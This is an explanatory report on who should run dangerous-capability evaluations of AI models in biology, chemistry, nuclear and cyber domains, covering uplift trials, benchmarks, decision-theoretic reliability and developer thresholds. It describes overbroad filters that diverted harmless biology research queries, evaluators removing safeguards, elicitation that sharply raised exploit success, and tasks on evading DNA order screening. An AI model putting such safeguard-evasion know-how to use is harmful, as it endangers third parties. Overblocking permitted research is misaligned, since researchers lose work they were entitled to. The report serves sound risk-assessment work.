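# Who should run AI capability evaluations in high-stakes domains: expertise, reliability and access

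## The decision, the steps of an evaluation and the bodies that could run it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or can help a person do. Developers (the companies that train the models) run these tests before they release a new model, as do government institutes and outside organisations. Some tests cover high-stakes domains, where misuse of a model could cause mass harm to third parties. The domains usually listed are biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and serious cyberattacks.

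Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, faced this kind of decision in 2025, when it was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and needed to know whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the technical report on the model, covers trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon, probing by experts, virology tasks, questions about bioweapons, and attempts to evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Performance had improved so much that, as Anthropic later explained, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science or engineering background who set out to develop such weapons. The company released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include measures to stop the model from assisting with certain weapons-related tasks, and described this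 as a precaution.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, counted twelve developers that had published a frontier safety policy by April 2026. In such a policy, a company commits in advance to specific safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. Nearly all of the policies set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for cyberattack. Crossing a high threshold can mean that the model is not released publicly, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos because of its cyber abilities. Whoever evaluates a model therefore influences whether it is released, who gets access and with what safeguards. The evaluator could be a government body, an outside organisation, or the company that wants to sell the model.

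Capability is separate from how well a model's safeguards hold, and refusal rates measure the safeguards. When SecureBio, a US biosecurity nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. To measure capability, evaluators try to test a model without its safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got past it. For its April 2026 tests of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, SecureBio used versions with the biological content filter turned off.

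### Three methods

Most evaluations in these domains use benchmarks, expert red-teaming or uplift trials, and often all three.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators can run automatically on many models. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on everyday biology research tasks, such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions, which PhD-level virologists wrote to assess practical laboratory know-how. Benchmarks cover a lot of ground and are easy to repeat. In the draft guide announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST says they are especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every objective. Zhang points out that they don't capture the back-and-forth of real misuse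 well, in which a person asks, tries something and asks again. The GPT-5.5 versions that SecureBio tested beat every human expert score on its fixed question sets, which is strong evidence of the models' knowledge but weaker evidence that a novice could use it.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary. A virologist might push the model to plan an experiment, tell a promising idea from a poor one, or act as a laboratory assistant, and then report how far it got. The result is more a judgement than a score. Anthropic's exercises with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 led to the view that the model multiplied a researcher's efforts but did not produce truly novel insights. Different experts, or the same ones with more time and better tools, might have reached a different view, and Zhang warns that red-teaming results are sensitive to these differences.

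An uplift trial compares a group that has a model with a group that does not, to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as an offshoot of the randomised controlled trial, the standard experiment in medicine. In a trial from March 2026, researchers from the company Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave novices a set of biosecurity knowledge tasks. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with ordinary internet search.

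Anthropic's own trial for Claude was closer to the real worry. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the set-up. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. For the other six developers the entry was "None". Guidance on how to run such trials is still in the making: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft for comment on 24 November, with a deadline in February 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.)

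### Three tasks

Running an evaluation involves several jobs, and one body does not have to do them all. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a study of auditing in nine industries, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it.

Developing an evaluation starts with describing how the harm would come about and turning that description into questions a test can answer. Someone then has to write the tasks and the marking scheme, and work out the elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools or further training. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy memo from Oxford (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of a biology novice and a harmful pathogen. Developing that evaluation could involve questions from subject experts, prompting strategies, classified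 data on existing engineered pathogens, and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Collecting the evidence means running the test on the model and, in an uplift trial, on people too. Judging means deciding whether the results amount to a danger and how serious it is.

In the Claude trial, several firms shared the work. Two contracting companies, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants. The consultancy Deloitte graded the participants' plans against a detailed rubric, and Anthropic drew the conclusion about its model. This division of labour is less neat than it looks, because the tasks overlap at almost every point.

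Deloitte could grade a plan only against the rubric it had, and whoever wrote the rubric had already decided which steps toward building a weapon counted and how much weight each got. If the rubric left out a difficult step, careful grading would not correct the omission.

The choice of participants also affects the later steps. A trial of novices needs a definition of a novice, and the developers' published policies do not share one. In Zhang's survey, OpenAI's policy describes anyone with a basic relevant technical background, Amazon's describes a person who is not a subject-matter expert, and the policy of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes someone with only introductory biology. A result for one of these groups may not hold for another. A judge would therefore struggle to interpret the final scores without knowing who took the test, how long they had and what the comparison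 group could look up. With eight to ten people in a group, one or two unusually able participants could also move the average.

Elicitation also ties development to collection. Evaluators can write a question set without access to the model they will test, but people usually find good prompts and tools by trial and error on one specific model. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that developing such methods can take about as much access to the model as running the evaluation does.

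The decision also depends on the standard of proof. Anthropic added extra protections because its evidence could not rule out the danger. A judge who required positive proof of danger could have seen the same scores and released the model without those protections. The scores don't determine which standard to use, so someone has to choose one, preferably before the results arrive.

More capable models have made evaluation results harder to judge. In 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5 model had reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Outsiders can to some extent judge the results without running the evaluation, using what a company publishes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* did this for the next version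 of the model. The reviewers urged Anthropic to conduct independent risk assessments, but also to gather new evidence by developing new tests with third parties and running more evaluations with human participants.

### Four arrangements

Two public bodies come up often in this field. The American one is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in 2026. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. According to NIST, developers voluntarily bring CAISSI their most capable models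 before release. The British one is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

Thurnherr and colleagues set out four ways to organise the development of an evaluation. The same four serve for running it and judging it.

- A public body does the work alone. CAISSI, under its previous name, evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. The US and UK institutes have also tested a model together before its release, according to NIST.
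- A public body works with contractors or other outside partners. CAISSI and Scale AI produced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. CAISSI also has an agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models without exposing confidential data, the subject of ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.
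- An outside organisation works on its own, with money from a government, a foundation or a developer. SecureBio tests models for biological risk. METR, a research nonprofit, tested Mythos 5 for its ability to automate AI research.
- The developer does it. Anthropic's own assessments led it to conclude that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology, as it reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, a model it was about to release for anyone to download, for biological risk in August 2025. Most leading developers publish some account of their chemical and biological testing, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*.

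Real cases often don't fit neatly into one of these categories. The DualChem partnership is a joint research agreement, but the roles resemble those of a client and a contractor. One body can lead on developing an evaluation while another judges the results. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale brought the capacity to build good tests. Scale's head of policy said that the government has to be the one to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

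The word "contractor" is also ambiguous, because the client may be a government or the developer itself. In the Claude trial, SepalAI, Mercor and Deloitte worked for Anthropic, which developed the model being tested. Outside evaluators are also not always independent third parties in the strict sense, which requires that the developer neither pays nor selects them. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release because OpenAI gave it the opportunity.

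### The argument for letting the domain decide

One way to choose the kind of evaluator is to start from the kind of harm. This reasoning depends on reliability, which is how far one can trust an evaluation to find the capabilities a model has, report none that it lacks, and give the same result when repeated.

1. The graver the harm that a model could do in a domain, the more reliable an evaluation in that domain needs to be.
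2. More reliable evaluation needs methods that depend on deeper access to the model than an ordinary user has.
3. Deep access, secret knowledge and independence are unevenly held. Developers have the models and largely control who else can examine them, governments have the classified knowledge of weapons, and a developer has a stake in the result, as do the firms it pays.
4. The risk domain therefore bears on who should evaluate.

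The first two premises follow Thurnherr and colleagues, who put the second more cautiously, writing that the more reliable methods "can require more extensive access to a model". They were discussing who should develop evaluations, and the version above extends their reasoning to who should run and judge them. It concludes only that a domain can affect the choice of evaluator, not that it settles the choice. The answer may also differ for writing the test, running it and deciding what the result means.

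## How the risk domain sets the reliability an evaluation needs

The argument's first premise is that the more serious the harm, the more reliable the evaluation needs to be. This doesn't specify how many mistakes are acceptable for a given size of harm, but a simple rule from decision theory connects the two.

### Acting on an uncertain result

A false negative, or miss, leads a developer to release a dangerous model as if it were safe. A false positive, or false alarm, leads it to restrict a model that would have done no harm. Let Cm be the cost of a miss, Cf the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that the model is dangerous, given all the evidence so far. Treating the model as safe costs p × Cm on average, and treating it as dangerous costs (1 − p) × Cf. Caution is the cheaper choice when

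p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

If missing a danger and restricting a safe model are equally harmful, restrictions are justified when the chance of danger is above 50%. The more harmful a miss is by comparison, the lower that threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test misses 20% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 20 of those pass the test. Of the 900 safe models, 810 pass. A model that passes therefore has about a 2.4% chance (20/830) of being dangerous.

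Whether 2.4% is low enough depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the threshold for release is about 9%, and the developer can release the model. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%, and 2.4% is far too high. To meet that threshold with everything else unchanged, the miss rate would have to fall from 20% to below about 0.8%.

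In this example the highest tolerable miss rate is 8.1 × Cf/Cm, so a harm ten times worse needs a miss rate ten times lower. This quantifies the first premise. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the model's risk is above the threshold both before the test (10%) and after a clean result (2.4%). The developer should restrict the model either way, so the test makes no difference to the decision. A mediocre evaluation in a grave domain can even do harm if a clean result reassures people.

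### Guessing the costs

Nobody knows the values of Cm and Cf. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a similar estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which calculated that accidental laboratory releases could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, killing up to 80 million people. Other experts heavily contested the figures because they rested on so many assumptions.

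The top of that range is 23 times the bottom. Uncertainty about how bad a miss is makes the tolerable miss rate uncertain by the same factor, so the rule can't produce a precise figure for any real domain, but often a decision doesn't require one. The test in the example is good enough as long as a miss is less than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. Any ratio from 1,000 to 23,000 therefore leads to the same decision, but someone unsure whether the ratio is 10 or 100 can't tell whether the test is good enough. The decision also depends on the guess about how common dangerous models are. If only 1% were dangerous, a miss rate of just under 9% would be acceptable even at a ratio of 1,000.

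False alarms can also lead to deaths, because restrictions slow medical research. Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 could help a malicious actor, so its restrictions on the model weren't a response to a false alarm, but they affected harmless users in the same way. At launch, a filter sent almost all biology queries to a weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic cut these diversions by about 85%, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. To show why dangerous and harmless questions are hard to separate, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

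Lost research belongs in Cf. Including it raises the threshold, so a clean result doesn't have to be quite as convincing, but wrongful flags then count as more harmful. In the example, only 80 of the 170 models that the test flags are dangerous. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of safe models instead of 10%, about 90% of its flags would be correct. Higher stakes on either side therefore call for a better test, whether to make clean results more convincing or to make wrongful flags rarer. A developer can also undo a wrongful flag more easily than a missed danger, since it can rewrite a filter, as Anthropic did in a matter of weeks, but can't recall a released pathogen.

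### Four domains

The expected harm from missing a dangerous capability is an average over everything that could follow. Most misses would probably cause no harm, because nobody would try to misuse the model or the attempt would fail. The estimate depends on the worst case, but also on who might try to misuse the model, what else they would need and how quickly others would notice.

The possible harms vary enormously in scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for novel weapons at an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Harm on that scale is easiest to imagine in biology, because a contagious pathogen can spread far beyond where it is released. The death toll from a chemical agent depends on how much the attacker can make and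 disperse. A nuclear explosion could destroy a city, while a radiological device, which only scatters radioactive material, would do much less damage. Cyberattacks mostly cause economic damage, but attacks on hospitals or power grids can kill. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations because the potential harm is more severe.

The physical steps that a model cannot supply change this order, above all for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs fissile material and specialised equipment, and much of the necessary knowledge is classified. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "Nuclear and Radiological" only as an area for further research. Biology has weaker barriers. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that limited access to laboratories and sensitive materials is an obstacle, but not an absolute one. In chemistry, a model can design toxic molecules quickly,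 but somebody would still have to synthesise and spread them. Raman and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers made simple changes to a drug-discovery model, which then generated 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours. Some were new, and some had a higher predicted toxicity than known chemical warfare agents. A cyberattack has almost no physical steps, so a capable model can supply most of it.

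Biology is the domain where it is least clear how a model's help would lead to harm. The historical record is somewhat reassuring, since terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026). One possible explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't get from a text. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. This is weak evidence, because one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and growing a virus takes different skills. But the historical record is also a poor guide to what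 happens once AI can explain and troubleshoot each step. The Combating Terrorism Center's article concludes that terrorists, who are often well educated, will probably be able to create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not.

The route is clearer in the other domains, except for nuclear weapons. A tester can check whether a cyberattack works by running it against a copy of the target. For chemical weapons, the main doubt is whether a small group could make and disperse enough of an agent. Outsiders cannot study the nuclear route properly without access to secret information.

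Most evaluations of biological risk concentrate on novices, but the likely attacker may know more than a novice. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). The only misuse involving the company's most capable models in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, was one case of illicit copying. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A trial with novices shows little about how much a model would help a scientist or a state. Cyberattackers range from small criminal groups to governments, while a state is the most plausible builder of a nuclear weapon because building one requires fissile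 material.

Terrorist groups have begun to use AI. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that Boko Haram uses it in combat and daily operations, though this is far from making a pathogen. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government institutes now regard a major AI-enabled terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means as a credible concern, a list that does not include nuclear terrorism.

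A mistake does less damage if people notice it early. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that stakes in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity are relatively low for models that people can use only through the developer's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first, people would notice, and the developer could withdraw the model. This is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, which are frequent and vary in scale. It is less convincing for a contagious pathogen, because the first successful attempt could be catastrophic. A chemical attack would become obvious quickly, but only after people had been hurt. A nuclear project would take a long time and depend on closely guarded materials, which gives authorities more chances to discover it.

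Given these differences, biology needs the most reliable evaluations. Its worst case is among the most severe, its physical barriers are only moderate, and a mistake might not show until it was too late. Cyber capability comes next, though evaluations of a model that could attack critical systems by itself might need a miss rate as low as in biology. Chemical weapons rank somewhat lower because the harm doesn't spread. The worst case for nuclear weapons is terrible, but an AI evaluation that misses a dangerous capability adds little to the danger as long as the physical barriers hold. This ranking is a judgement, and it could change if, for example, laboratories that anyone could hire online took over the practical work in biology.

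### Thresholds for chemical and biological capability

Estimating the probability that a model is dangerous requires a definition of "dangerous", which developers provide through capability thresholds. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's current thresholds with the recommendations of Raman and colleagues.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention | Tools available in 2021 |
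| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Replaces scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a novel weapon | For the higher threshold, for example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Raman and colleagues | "Substantial": adds at least 25 percentage points to the chance of success, or to the accuracy or completeness of a plan, at any stage of an attack | "Severe": brings a non-expert up to expert level | The internet, scientific literature and technical manuals |

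For tests with other kinds of score, Raman and colleagues would set the lower threshold where a model closes half the gap between a non-expert and an expert, provided the gain is at least 10 points. They set it below expert level to leave a margin of safety. The margin matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can add capabilities later and the developer can't monitor or withdraw the models.

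A threshold in percentage points is easy to check but can miss large relative changes. If a model raised a novice's chance of getting through one stage of an attack from 1% to 20%, the chance would be twenty times as high, but the increase would still be under the 25-point threshold. The companies' definitions describe the danger more fully, but words such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave a lot to judgment. According to the commentary on OpenAI's framework, the framework's threshold for novices doesn't make clear whether the model has to enable 0.01% of them or all of them. Detecting help for one novice in 10,000 would require a very different trial from detecting an effect on the average participant.

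The dates in the last column fix the baseline against which evaluators compare each new model. If evaluators used the latest rival as the baseline instead, a dangerous model could look harmless because the rival already gave the same help.

The thresholds keep changing. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the company added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the threshold for novel weapons again in May. It now describes a well-resourced team as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international universities. An evaluation built for the 2025 threshold would have needed a different target a year later.

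None of these definitions specifies how sure an evaluator must be that a model falls below the threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed the threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that use of their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Both approaches fit the decision rule, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe when the stakes are high. Neither company specifies an acceptable miss rate for its threshold.

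### Adding safeguards without proof

If a developer can take precautions without waiting for proof, perhaps the evaluation doesn't need to be so reliable. This is the most serious challenge to the first premise, because developers do act this way. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and in August 2026 OpenAI did something similar in cybersecurity with Astra, a model then still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), early results were strong enough that the company could not rule out its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. While it was still measuring the capability, OpenAI tightened its security, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all the model's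 agentic uses for risky actions.

Under the decision rule, strong safeguards can make a less reliable test acceptable. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but safeguards would stop 99% of the harm from a miss. If the choice is between releasing the model with those safeguards and holding it back, the ratio falls to 10, and a test that misses 20% of dangerous models is good enough again. If the safeguards stop only two thirds of the harm, the ratio is still over 300 and the test is not good enough.

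A developer can use a weaker capability test only if it has reliable evidence that its safeguards work. Safeguards sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's biological filters had been off for contractors' exchanges for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

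The challenge mostly fails for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards. Zhang notes that OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Releasing such a model is irreversible, so nearly all the assurance that it is safe has to come from a clean evaluation result.

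Precaution also restricts developers more at higher thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A false alarm at the "Critical" level slows the developer's own research, which gives the developer a strong reason to want better evidence.

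Graver harm calls for a more reliable capability evaluation mainly when a finding of no dangerous capability would lead the developer to drop a precaution or release something it cannot take back. If the developer will apply strong, well-tested safeguards whatever the result, extra reliability is worth much less.

### Showing danger and showing safety

Evaluations are worst at supporting clean results. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Completing a task proves that a model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right way to use the model. They have no principled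 method for telling whether they have reached its limit.

On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of software flaw. The Naptime project then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone relying on the first result would have badly underestimated the model. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

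Some easy tests reverse the asymmetry Krueger describes. A model that cannot answer basic virology questions, even with careful prompting, is unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus, so a poor score is good evidence of safety. OpenAI uses some of its automated tests this way. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. For years developers could get reassurance from these tests with little effort, but as models came to do well on them, evaluators were left with harder questions and less decisive answers. That helps to explain why Anthropic, as Zhang reports, could not confidently rule out in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

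Evaluators also cannot easily prove that their miss rate is low enough. To measure it directly, they would need a collection of models already known to be dangerous. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.8%, the figure from the example, they would have to test about 370 such models, each an independent case, without missing one, and no such collection exists. In the most serious domains, then, trust in a clean result has to depend mainly on how the evaluators worked, and above all on whether they tried harder and more skilfully than an attacker would.

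Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could pass that test in principle, though they judged in 2024 that existing evaluations did not. For misuse, evaluators need to find only what human attackers could find. They can probably outdo amateurs, but they may well fall short of a state with specialists and a large budget, and they can't easily tell by how much because such states keep the extent of their abilities secret. Their main advantage is access that attackers lack, such as permission to train the model further for dangerous tasks or versions of it without safety training. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

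## How reliable biological and chemical evaluations are

SecureBio ran its virology test at least ten times on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and reported an average score of 52.0%, give or take 0.3 points, so anyone who repeats the measurement should get nearly the same number. It is much less certain how much danger that score indicates, because the test consists of questions on a screen and the worry is that someone will grow a virus.

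A repeatable score is one part of reliability. Validity is separate, and means that the test measures the real-world danger people take it to measure. It is hard to get both in biology, because the tests with the most repeatable scores least resemble laboratory work, while the experiments closest to that work give results with wide margins of error.

### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outscore 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post published by METR (2026). Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial that summer to find out how informative such scores were, and one of the trial's organisers wrote the METR post. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

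The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each person worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a description of each goal, but no instructions for reaching it. Seventy-six participants could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before learning their group.

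The team took unusual care to limit bias. It registered its main measure before the trial began and its statistical plan before anyone could connect results to groups. An independent statistician assigned the participants to groups. Two coordinators collected samples under code names and mixed the groups together, so the people assessing the samples didn't know who had used a model. The participants themselves inevitably knew. After the study ended, the researchers lowered the success threshold for one task because they had supplied too little material to reach the original one. They made this change before they knew how it would affect either group.

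The main measure was whether participants completed a core workflow of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

The model group did better on most other measures. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The model group also finished that task about six days earlier. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

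Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated about a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are compatible with anything from a modest decrease in success to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, although alternative versions of the model produced similar estimates.

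### What a trial of this size can detect

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% without models and 27% with them. The workflow was much harder than these figures implied, and a trial with nine successes in total provides little evidence about small differences.

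A standard approximation gives the number of people n that each group needs:

n ≈ [zα √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + zβ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without models, p₂ is the rate with them, and p̄ is their average. The trial used a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, which makes zα 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, zβ is 0.84. The table applies the formula to the 6.6% baseline. Its figures are approximate, and the exact test the trial used would raise the required numbers slightly.

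| True success rate with models | Chance that 76 people per group would detect it | People per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2% (double the baseline) | About 39% | About 250 |
| 20% (triple) | About 79% | About 78 |
| 31.6% (25 points higher) | About 99% | About 30 |

With 76 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only a rise to about 20%. Hong and colleagues' calculation roughly agrees, giving a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

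Whether that is good enough depends on the threshold. Raman and colleagues set the lower danger threshold at a gain of 25 percentage points. The main result is well below this, with a rough 95% interval for the difference in completion running from 9 points worse with models to 6 points better. But they apply the threshold to any stage of an attack, and for cell culture the same rough calculation gives an interval from 2 points worse to 29 points better, so the trial doesn't quite exclude a gain of 25 points there.

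The trial would have missed a doubling about three times in five, which makes it a weak test for anyone who considers a doubling dangerous. In the earlier example, the tolerable miss rate was 0.8% if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Reducing the chance of missing a doubling to that level would take roughly 670 people per group.

This evidence doesn't show how much doubling the success rate in the laboratory would add to the risk of an attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In the original trial, a fivefold effect would have meant a success rate of 33%, which the trial would almost certainly have detected. The forecasts are informed guesses, and the forecasters had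 no record of past AI-enabled outbreaks to learn from.

The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that made it both easier and harder. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the work, so the success rates probably overstate what a novice could do alone. But participants couldn't study at home, ask anybody for help or continue past the eighth week, all of which a determined person could do. It's hard to say which set of differences matters more for uplift, because uplift depends on the gap between the groups and not on how well either did.

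### Why computer-based tests give a different answer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the laboratory trial. As mentioned earlier, it found that novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks when they had models. The study used eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a science background worked on six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer tasks that required coding, typically one each, either with models or with only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

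Across all tasks, access to models multiplied accuracy by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

Better AI can't explain the gap, because the models were mostly of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, and both studies offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Chance is not a good explanation either, because the laboratory trial's pooled interval ends at 2.62, almost exactly where this study's begins, although one study measured task completion and the other measured answer accuracy.

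The computer-based study also has weaknesses. Six of its eight task sets depended on ten people, some participants already had experience of testing models, and a few found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the "better than experts" result applies only to experts working under that limit. But these problems would have to be very large to produce a fourfold effect if there were really none.

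*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests models without a novice user. Eight leading models received software tools and three tasks: designing DNA fragments, evading the screening of DNA orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot that handles liquids. Each model attempted each task ten times. Paid biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience attempted the same tasks without AI, for up to five hours each and 175 hours in all. They averaged 33%, 22% and 20%. Every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, and some had perfect scores on the design and robot tasks. The models did worst on the screening task, which has no published method to follow.

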